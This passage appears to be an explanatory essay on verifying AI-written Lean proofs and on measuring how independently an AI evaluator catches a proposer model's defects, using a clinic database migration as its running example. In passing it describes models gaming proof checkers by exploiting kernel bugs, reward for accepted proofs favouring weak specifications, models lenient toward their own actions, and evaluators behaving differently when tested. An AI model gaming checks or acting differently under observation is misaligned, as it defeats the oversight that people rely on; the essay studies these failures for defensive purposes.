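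Even that proof did not cover everything the program relied on. Infosec Decoded's *Formally Verified Code* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude ran the program 105 million times on unusual inputs and found two bugs, both outside the verified code. A commenter in bumbledraven's Hacker News thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes an explanation that the first bug was in a part nobody had written a specification for, and the second was in the software that runs Lean programs.

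A simulator runs a whole plan in a copy of its setting, as a trial conversion runs on a copy of the clinic's database. It can reveal effects nobody thought to test for. But it covers only the situations someone simulates, and its results are only as accurate as the copy.

### When one misreading passes through both

According to the Lean reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author intended.

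Suppose the supplier's model writes a specification for the date conversion that wrongly requires the first two digits to become the month. It then writes a program that does this and proves that the program meets the specification. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but appointments on 3 April still move to 4 March. Separate teams can misread an ambiguous specification in the same way, but here the same model wrote both the specification and the program, so a single misreading can put the same error in both.

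*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses the extreme value theorem to illustrate the problem. By this theorem, every continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 including both ends, attains its maximum. The paper gives three translations of the theorem into Lean. In the table, K is the set and f is the function.

| Version | Meaning | Is it provable? |
|---|---|---|
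| A | If K is compact and not empty, there is one x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | Yes, and it is the intended theorem |
| B | The same, without the condition that K is not empty | No, because it is false when K is empty |
| C | If K is compact and not empty, then for every y in K there is some x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | Yes, by choosing x = y |

All three are well-formed statements in Lean. Trying to prove them exposes the mistake in B, which omits the requirement that the set be nonempty. B is still the most literal translation, because the English sentence also leaves out this requirement, which mathematicians take for granted. A and C both have valid proofs, but C allows a different x for each y, so it does not establish that the function has a maximum.

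The clinic could get a migration specification wrong in a similar way. Requiring every appointment in the new database to match one in the old database rules out invented appointments, but an empty new database would satisfy that requirement. To rule out lost appointments, the specification must also require every appointment in the old database to match one in the new database. If the supplier rewards its model for finished proofs, the reward favors the weaker first requirement, because it is easier to prove.

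A statement can also have conditions that nothing satisfies. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a supposed theorem that primes are odd, with the added condition that the prime equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the theorem is true but useless, and Lean accepts its proof.

### An audit of 161 specifications

Specification errors are common even in carefully written collections. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. Three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, wrote their own specifications from the descriptions and tried to prove them equivalent to the references. When a proof was impossible, the agent had to explain which specification was wrong, or whether both were reasonable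 readings of the description.

The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. It counted a reference as flawed if any of Claude's runs found a bug in it, so frequent false alarms would have inflated the total. Sosso and colleagues therefore checked Claude's arguments by hand and compared its findings with those of the other two agents, whose reports did not count toward the total. GPT-5.4 judged the reference faulty on 76 of 81 entries (the 80 flawed references and one entry with a faulty supporting definition), and Kimi did so on 62. Finally, the CLEVER team reviewed every finding and accepted them all.

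Of the 80 flawed references, 48 expressed the requirement incorrectly in Lean. In 15 problems, the author had written "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". At the clinic, this mistake would turn "if an appointment is active, it must be in the new database" into "every appointment is active and in the new database". One cancelled appointment would make that impossible, so the checker could not accept any plan. The clinic would soon notice. A specification that requires too little is more dangerous, because defective programs can satisfy it.

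Proving programs correct revealed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. On most of the others, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification. Claude did this on 34 entries, GPT-5.4 on 33 and Kimi on 24. Comparing two separately written specifications revealed far more of the errors.

Comparison can also fail. On five of the 81 flawed entries, at least one agent proved its own specification equivalent to the reference. In these cases, the agent had repeated the reference's bug or reused its faulty definition, or neither specification could be satisfied.

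The agents also wrote programs for their own specifications. Kimi proved that its program met its own specification on 140 problems, but its own comparison with the reference found the specification to be a reasonable reading of the description on only about 118 of them. Some of those comparisons failed, so the difference is not a count of mistakes. Still, a finished proof did not guarantee that the specification was right.

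*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on five other Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with machine-checked evidence such as a counterexample. Many of the variants overlap, so the totals are not error rates.

One hazard they looked for is that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose the supplier specifies that the number of old appointments minus the number of new ones must be zero. The supplier could then prove that a migration meets this specification even if it duplicates half of 1,000 appointments, leaving 1,500.

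### Checking that a translation is faithful

Mohammad and Sheikh tested several ways to detect mistranslated statements. They made most of the mistranslations by applying fixed rules, such as dropping a condition or swapping "for every" and "there is". The table gives the share of mistranslations each method caught while wrongly flagging about 3% of faithful translations (2% for the first method).

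| Method | Mistranslations caught |
|---|---|
| Check that the statement is well formed | 11.4% |
| Try to prove the statement | 41.2% |
| Translate it back into English and compare | 58.9% |
| Ask a language model to compare the two versions | 63.3% |
| Test what the statement implies and what implies it | 89.6% |

In the last method, which is their own, a language model lists claims that should follow from the English statement, or that should be enough to prove it, and Lean tests whether the same is true of the formal statement. The 89.6% may be too favorable, because the method looks for the same kinds of mistake that the fixed rules introduced. On 384 translations written by an AI system, the method's verdicts agreed with experts' verdicts more closely than a language model's did (kappa 0.77 versus 0.58).

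The method also has a logical weakness. It treats two statements as equivalent if each provably implies the other, but this is true of any two theorems that Lean can prove. By that standard, versions A and C of the extreme value theorem are equivalent. The method distinguishes such statements only when its prover fails to find a proof within 30 seconds. Sosso and colleagues' comparisons are less exposed to this problem because their two specifications had to agree about every possible program.

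Mathematicians need such checks because AI systems now translate whole research papers. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, built a system called Theo that checks each translated statement in several stages:

1. A program strips the comments from the Lean code. The AI that wrote the code also wrote the comments, which could lead a reader to see the intended meaning instead of the actual one.
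2. Two different models each translate the bare code back into English without seeing the original statement, and then compare the result with the original.
3. Two different models also compare the code with the original directly.
4. Another agent reviews every difference that these checks report. A single confirmed error is enough to reject the translation.

This applies blind review to a specification, but the names of definitions can still hint at the intended meaning. The agent in the last stage may also dismiss a real difference.

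Theo has two further protections. When it needs a new definition, it tries to prove well-known facts about the defined concept, much as a programmer writes unit tests, and treats failure as a sign that the definition may be wrong. Once Theo settles on a statement, a program checks that the prover has not changed any character of it. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used the system on the main theorems of seven papers and had human experts check the resulting statements.

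Back-translation could help the clinic by turning the date specification into a sentence such as "the first two digits give the month", which the receptionist can correct without reading Lean. A model comparing that sentence with the clinic's request might miss the error. The request may ask only for the dates to stay the same, in which case the sentence doesn't contradict it, and a model that assumes the American date order would have no reason to flag it.

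### A bug in the Lean kernel

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it because of a programming mistake. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

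Lean users guard against such bugs by running other checkers on the same proof. The two best-known are nanoda and lean4lean. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda separately, in a different programming language, and it did not have the kernel's bug, but a slightly older version had an unrelated flaw and also accepted Kumar's file. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because he had ported the relevant part of the official code.

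So lean4lean did not independently check that part of the proof, although it was a separate program by another author. The separately written checker did, because a false proof would have to exploit a different flaw in each program to pass both. De Moura also reports that an OpenAI system later found more mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

Even so, it would be wrong to multiply the two checkers' failure probabilities. An accidental mistake is very unlikely to hit two unrelated flaws at once, but according to the Lean (2026) release notes, an author searching for gaps can combine them. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that his file also passed nanoda, but he cannot rule out that the AI had seen a report of nanoda's flaw.

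It is uncertain how often AI systems will look for such gaps without being asked. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless told to. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an earlier bug, outside the kernel, that made Lean report success for unfinished proofs. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards those accepted because of a bug. Lean's manual advises treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious.

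*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four more kernels that Lean's developers have since added. Under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. In November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

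The proof about con-leche does not cover the compiler that turns it into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the kernel into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. Copying the method does little harm here because the proof already covers it, whereas lean4lean copied official code that contained a bug. Con-leche and con-ron also use different compilers, so a compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

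### Four questions about AI-written proofs

The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions to ask before relying on Lean code, especially if an AI system wrote it.

| Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | The code proves a weaker theorem |
| Does the code compile? | The proof fails when someone else runs it |
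| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | The proof assumes something it should have proved |
| Does the code exploit a bug in the official kernel? | The kernel accepts an invalid proof |

Answering the first question usually takes a person who knows both Lean and the subject. The blog post gives a plausible but false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. It is false because natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands of lines.

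The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The Xena Project considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that those definitions are right. That is reasonable here, since a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the classification false and unprovable. A proof would not be good evidence against an error like the one in version C of the extreme value theorem, which made the statement easier to prove.

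Checked code may also not state the paper's main theorem, as was the case for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code. OpenAI had not claimed that the code for those results stated the main theorem, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that it did.

Compiling a proof's code can require a very large computer. One blogger ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores.

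Lean's comparator tool helps with the third question. It takes a file containing the statement, a file containing the proof, and a list of the assumptions the proof may use. The supplier can write the statement and the list, and let the AI write only the proof. For the fourth question, comparator can run nanoda as a second checker.

Agreement between kernels cannot settle the first question. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an AI-written website's audit of its own 26 Lean files using the four questions. Six kernels accepted every file, yet 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. The kernels had all checked the same formal statements, not the sentences on the site.

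### Written proofs and formal proofs

A formal proof may also differ from the written argument that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model was supposed to translate this argument into Lean, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

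Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. In one step, the written paper controls a quantity using four additional derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. In another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. The Lean proof does establish the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong.

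A close translation can expose errors that a looser one would silently repair. Theo found a counterexample to a supporting lemma in a published paper because it checked the argument against the paper's exact definitions. The paper's main theorems may still be true, but one of its proofs does not work as written.

The same gap could cause trouble at the clinic. Suppose the supplier proves that a conversion program is correct, and an engineer then writes a faster version from the program's English description. The proof does not apply to the faster version, so to keep the guarantee, the executor has to run the exact program the supplier proved correct.

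### Plans that act on the world

"No appointment will be lost" is a claim about disks, software and people, so proving it requires a formal description of how they behave, called a world model. A proof can show that the plan meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. Artificial Wasteland found several "model gaps" on its website. These were cases in which a file contained a proof about a formal definition and the page applied the result to the real thing.

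Suppose the clinic's world model includes every table in the inventory and assumes that nobody changes the old database during the migration. The supplier proves that the plan copies every appointment. The proof is valid, but the clinic loses its home visits because the inventory left them out. It also loses an appointment that the receptionist booked on Saturday morning, after copying had started.

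In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), davidad, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed building AI systems around a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier checks a proof that the AI's output meets the specification in the world model. Because this check does not rely on the AI's honesty, a very capable but untrusted model could propose the output. The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI program.

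The world model can assign probabilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, in which case a proof limits the chance of harm but does not rule it out. The model can also be made deliberately cautious by allowing for more outcomes than are likely to occur. For example, the clinic's model could allow staff to add appointments at any time, so a plan would pass only if it copied late additions too. But if the model allows for too many outcomes, no useful plan will pass.

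Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. He argued that nobody has an accurate enough model, or enough data about the starting conditions, for many of the most important dangers, such as engineered viruses. This objection is strong for biology or politics but weaker for a database, because engineers designed it and can describe its behavior precisely.

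Supporters reply that a model needs to be accurate only about the things that affect safety, and that monitoring can stop a plan when events no longer match the model. At the clinic, a program could pause the migration if the number of old appointments changed during copying. Monitoring helps only if someone can detect the change in time and stopping is still safe. In this case, the program would have to pause the migration before the plan deleted the old database.

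If a plan passes the checker and still causes harm, at least one of three things must have gone wrong. The specification allowed the harm, the world did not behave as the model described, or the checker accepted an invalid proof. Therefore:

P(plan is accepted and causes harm) ≤ P(specification is wrong) + P(world model is wrong) + P(checker is wrong)

The bound holds even if the three kinds of failure are correlated, since adding their probabilities does not assume independence. But the probabilities have to apply to the plans the proposer submits, which may exploit gaps in the specification or world model far more often than ordinary plans would.

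If the specification is wrong for 3% of the supplier's plans, the world model for 2%, and the checker for 0.001%, the bound is 5.001%. Even a perfect checker would lower it only to 5%. The supplier would gain more by asking the receptionist to read a plain-English version of the specification and searching the old database for tables missing from the inventory.

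## How to test whether a separation is real

To measure how much its evaluator protects the clinics, the supplier has to know which plans were bad and what the evaluator did with each one. Approval rates alone don't provide this information.

### What approval rates leave open

If 10 of 1,000 migration plans are defective, an evaluator that rejects exactly those 10 approves 99% of the plans, and one that rejects nothing approves 100%. A high approval rate, or high agreement with the proposer, therefore does not show whether the evaluator would stop a bad plan.

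A strict evaluator can reduce its own rejections by improving the work it receives. National Academies Press' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, which examines how NASA checked Space Shuttle software, reports the US Air Force's view that the mere presence of a capable independent team gives developers a reason to work carefully. It calls the number of problems found an important indicator of a review's success, but not the only one. To measure this benefit at the clinics, the supplier would also have to run the proposer on copies of the databases, without an evaluator, and count the bad plans it would have carried out.

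### A test on the proposer's own defects

A more direct test has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of the proposer's plans before the evaluator sees them.
2. Identify the defective plans using a source that neither component controls, such as a trial conversion checked against the printed diary.
3. Have the evaluator review the whole sample as it would in use. Count the defective plans it accepts and the sound plans it rejects.
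4. Have it review another proposer's defective plans for similar clinics.
5. Sort both sets of defects by difficulty and compare the miss rates within each group.

Sampling before review avoids a distorted list of defects. The miss rate would be 0% if the supplier used only defective plans that the evaluator had rejected, and 100% if it used only defects that clinics complained about after a migration.

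The outside source also has to record whatever might go wrong. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade audit evidence by who could have altered it, but warn that even an unaltered record may cover too little. They cite a monitoring project in which 298 web pages changed between visits. A check that compared only page lengths would have missed 294 of them, because their lengths stayed exactly the same. Similarly, counting appointments before and after a migration would miss the date error.

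In the third step, the evaluator should review each plan in the same kind of conversation as in normal use, because models can be lenient toward their own actions.

Suppose the supplier collects 200 defective plans from each proposer, all from different clinics. Several engineers, working separately, look for each defect, and the supplier calls a defect easy if most of them find it.

| Defects | Missed, supplier's proposer | Missed, other proposer |
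|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 80 (10%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| Hard | 96 of 120 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| All | 104 of 200 (52%) | 45 of 200 (22.5%) |

The evaluator misses 52% of the supplier's own defects. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 45% to 59%, calculated as m ± 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n) for a miss rate m measured on n defects. The separation is therefore real but weak, since about half the bad plans pass evaluation.

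Most of the gap between the two proposers comes from the difficulty of their defects. If the other proposer's defects had the same mix as the supplier's, 40% easy and 60% hard, the evaluator would miss 40% of them (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 60%). That leaves a gap of 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 22). The evaluator seems to be worse at catching the supplier's defects, but it would also miss many equally hard defects from the other proposer.

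Even a gap of zero would not prove independence. If both proposers and the evaluator had learned to read 03/04 as 4 March, the evaluator would miss the date error equally often in both sets. Using language models to rate difficulty would hide the problem further, because a mistake they all make would look like a defect that is hard to find. The example therefore uses engineers as raters, and they should have the diary to work from.

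Several of these steps come from earlier studies. Popov and Strigini argued for measuring a checker on the failures of the program it checks, Roytburg and colleagues compared one model's bad answers with another's, and Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by difficulty. The sampling rule, the engineers' ratings and the adjustment for difficulty are inferred from this work and from ordinary statistics. None of these studies ran the whole procedure.

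The confidence intervals also assume that the 200 defects are separate pieces of evidence. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had models extract the listed hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs. The researchers' highest estimate of its failure rate was 3.6% when they treated the runs as independent, but 33.5% when they counted each chemical only once. Similarly, the supplier would learn much less from 200 defective plans if they came from ten clinics than if each came from a different clinic.

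### When another model writes the errors

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed which model wrote the errors while keeping the questions and error types the same. Seven language models chose between a correct answer and one with a single deliberate error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship, an overstated claim or a missing qualification. GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers to 2,092 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote new ones for 200 of those questions, following the same instructions.

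Every evaluator did worse on Claude's errors. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Evaluator | Invented fact | Reversed logic | Overstated claim | Missing qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38 | 22 | 17 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37 | 24 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
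| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 22 | 12 | 16 |

The average fall across the five measures was 17.8 points. The fifth measure was whether an evaluator chose correctly with the answers in either order. The evaluators' ranking changed little on four of the measures, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 1.00. The correlation for missing qualifications was 0.25, but the evaluators' scores on Claude's errors were too close together to rank reliably.

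Such a test can therefore help the supplier choose an evaluator, but it may badly underestimate how many defects that evaluator will miss. On the full set of GPT-4o's errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly on 97% of the questions with invented facts. If the smaller sample was typical, a 22-point fall means its miss rate rose from about 3% to about 25%.

An evaluator's score is an average over one generator's errors, so it does not transfer to another generator's. Two models asked to invent a fact will change different details and word them differently, and an evaluator may notice one change more easily than the other. GPT-4o rated the two sets of errors almost equally subtle, at 3.82 and 3.88 out of 5, so a model's difficulty ratings are a poor way to match defects, and how often reviewers find them is a better guide.

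The results don't suggest that evaluators were especially bad at spotting errors from their own model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest average fall, even though it wrote the new errors, and GPT-4o did much worse when it stopped judging its own errors. Claude was also the strongest evaluator on the original set, which may explain part of this. Another likely reason is that both models wrote these errors on purpose.

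### Planted faults

Planted faults are defects that an experimenter inserts deliberately, like the dangerous commands Anthropic showed its paid testers. The experimenter knows where each fault is without needing an outside source to confirm it, and can include dangerous kinds that rarely occur naturally.

The weakness of planted errors, as in Song's experiment, is that a model can usually recognize the ones it plants. The supplier's proposer might swap two columns or skip a table, but it is unlikely to plant the misreading of the date 03/04. An evaluator made from the same model could therefore catch every planted error and still miss the misread date.

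Li and colleagues also tested the seven evaluators on JudgeBench, where the wrong answers are ordinary model mistakes. On average, the evaluators chose the wrong answer on 14% of questions with planted factual errors, compared with 29% of JudgeBench's knowledge questions. For logic, they chose it on 4% of questions with planted errors and 29% of JudgeBench's reasoning questions. The two tests use different questions, and their categories match only roughly, so the difference may be only partly due to the errors being planted.

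If an evaluator misses many obvious planted faults, the supplier has good evidence that the separation is weak, but catching them all is much weaker evidence that it is strong. The supplier could make the test more realistic by copying the proposer's past mistakes into new plans instead of having a model invent mistakes.

### The share of failures with a common cause

Safety engineers often describe dependence between redundant components with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures caused by something that affects the whole group at once. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems.

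*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) explains that these failures need both a cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. At the clinic, the ambiguous date is the cause, and the text both models were trained on is the coupling factor. The supplier can address the cause by having the database export months as words, or address the coupling by having the evaluator check dates against the diary.

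Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta factor to an AI auditor and the system it audits. If the proposer and the evaluator each fail on 100 of 1,000 clinics and the beta factor is 0.46, common causes make both fail on the same 46 clinics. Each also fails independently on 54 of the other 954, and those failures coincide at about three clinics (54 × 54/954). The evaluator therefore misses about 49 of the proposer's 100 defective plans. It would miss about 14 with a beta factor of 0.05, and ten with no common causes.

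The beta factor of 0.46 is a rough estimate based on Kohli's panel of nine models, which Ghanem and Al-Bander treat as two effective votes. Kohli's measured error correlation of 0.391 gives a beta factor of about 0.42. Both are far above the 0.005 to 0.05 that, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander, is expected under IEC 61508 for diverse programmable electronics. But Kohli's models were classifying sentence pairs and were wrong much more than 10% of the time, so the estimate may not hold for reviews of migration plans.

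The beta-factor model also implies that adding evaluators exposed to the same common causes can never reduce the misses below 46, but that limit might not exist. The same failure rates and pairwise correlation also fit a model in which each defect has its own difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee. Nine evaluators would all fail on 4.64% of cases under the beta-factor model, compared with 0.94% under the difficulty model. Pairs of evaluators fail together equally often in both models, so the supplier would have to test at least three evaluators on the same defects to tell which model fits better.

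### Technical, managerial and financial independence

A test result also depends on who runs the test and who can change the evaluator afterward. The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, a standard for checking that systems and software meet their requirements and serve their purpose, divides a reviewing team's independence into three kinds (IEEE, 2005). NASA uses the same three kinds for safety-critical software. The table applies them to a company that supplies both the proposer and the evaluator.

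| Kind of independence | What IEEE 1012 requires | One developer supplies both roles |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Reviewers who did not develop the software form their own view of the problem and use their own tools | Both components may share a base model, training data and tests |
| Managerial | A separate organization decides what to check and how, and reports its findings without restrictions | The developer writes the evaluator's prompt, sets its threshold and can delay bad results |
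| Financial | An organization independent of the developer controls the review budget | The developer can cut trial conversions to save money, and may lose sales if the evaluator rejects many plans |

The closest arrangement in the standard is internal verification, where the developer's own staff check the system. IEEE considers all three kinds of independence compromised, partly because the reviewers may share the assumptions that led the developers to miss an error. The benefit is that the reviewers already know the system. Similarly, an AI developer can see logs and earlier versions of its models that an outsider may not.

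The clinics could gain managerial independence by choosing the test plans themselves and receiving the results at the same time as the developer. Paying for the tests from their own budget would add financial independence. Neither change would provide technical independence if the outside tester used the proposer's base model as the evaluator.

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with a mathematical model of audits. In their example, an outside firm audits an AI system using a model from the same family. For the type of fault the firm handles worst, it finds and reports 8.9% of the faults the system missed. The corresponding figure is 51.6% for an internal team that uses models from other vendors, plus an ordinary program for the checks that a program can do. Both percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of real audits. They also recommend limiting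 the independence grade when a vendor won't disclose what its model was built from, on the principle that "unknown is not independent".

### Rare defects

If an evaluator catches all of n independent defects, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. A perfect score on 200 defects is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.5%, even for defects like the ones in the test.

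The test provides little evidence about kinds of defect it did not include. Suppose one plan in 10,000 deletes a database that has no usable backup. A random sample of 2,000 plans has only about an 18% chance of containing such a plan. Planted faults can cover such dangers, but only those that someone has thought of.

### Behavior that changes under testing

An evaluator may also behave differently in a test. For example, a model could recognize a test clinic because every patient has the same birthday, and then check the plan more thoroughly than usual. Human reviewers may instead be less careful, as Anthropic's testers may have been.

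The supplier can reduce this problem by mixing test plans with real ones and checking a random sample of real approvals afterward. It can also compare how many files the evaluator opens for test plans and for real ones. If the evaluator does much less work on real plans, the test probably overstates how well it evaluates them.

The evaluator in use may differ from the one the supplier tested. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a software package can load a reduced set of rules without warning, so they want audits to record the configuration actually running. At the clinic, the supplier should confirm that the deployed evaluator has the same prompt, tools and access to the diary as it had in the test.

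### Dependence that grows with retraining

Retraining the proposer can raise the miss rate of an unchanged evaluator. Suppose the evaluator catches 60 of the proposer's 100 defective plans, and training on the evaluator's verdicts stops the proposer from making 50 of those 60 mistakes. The proposer now writes 50 defective plans, and the evaluator still misses 40 of them, so the miss rate rises from 40% to 80%.

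The clinics still have 40 bad migrations after rejections of defective plans fall from 60 to 10, so the drop in rejections doesn't mean they are better off. Training the evaluator on plans that the supplier wrongly believed were sound could lead to more bad migrations by teaching it to approve the same defects.

Li and colleagues recommend measuring an evaluator again when developers update it. The supplier should also remeasure the evaluator after updating the proposer, using new plans that neither component saw in training. This requires checking more plans as the proposer improves. To find 200 defects, the supplier has to check about 2,000 plans when 10% are defective and about 4,000 when 5% are.
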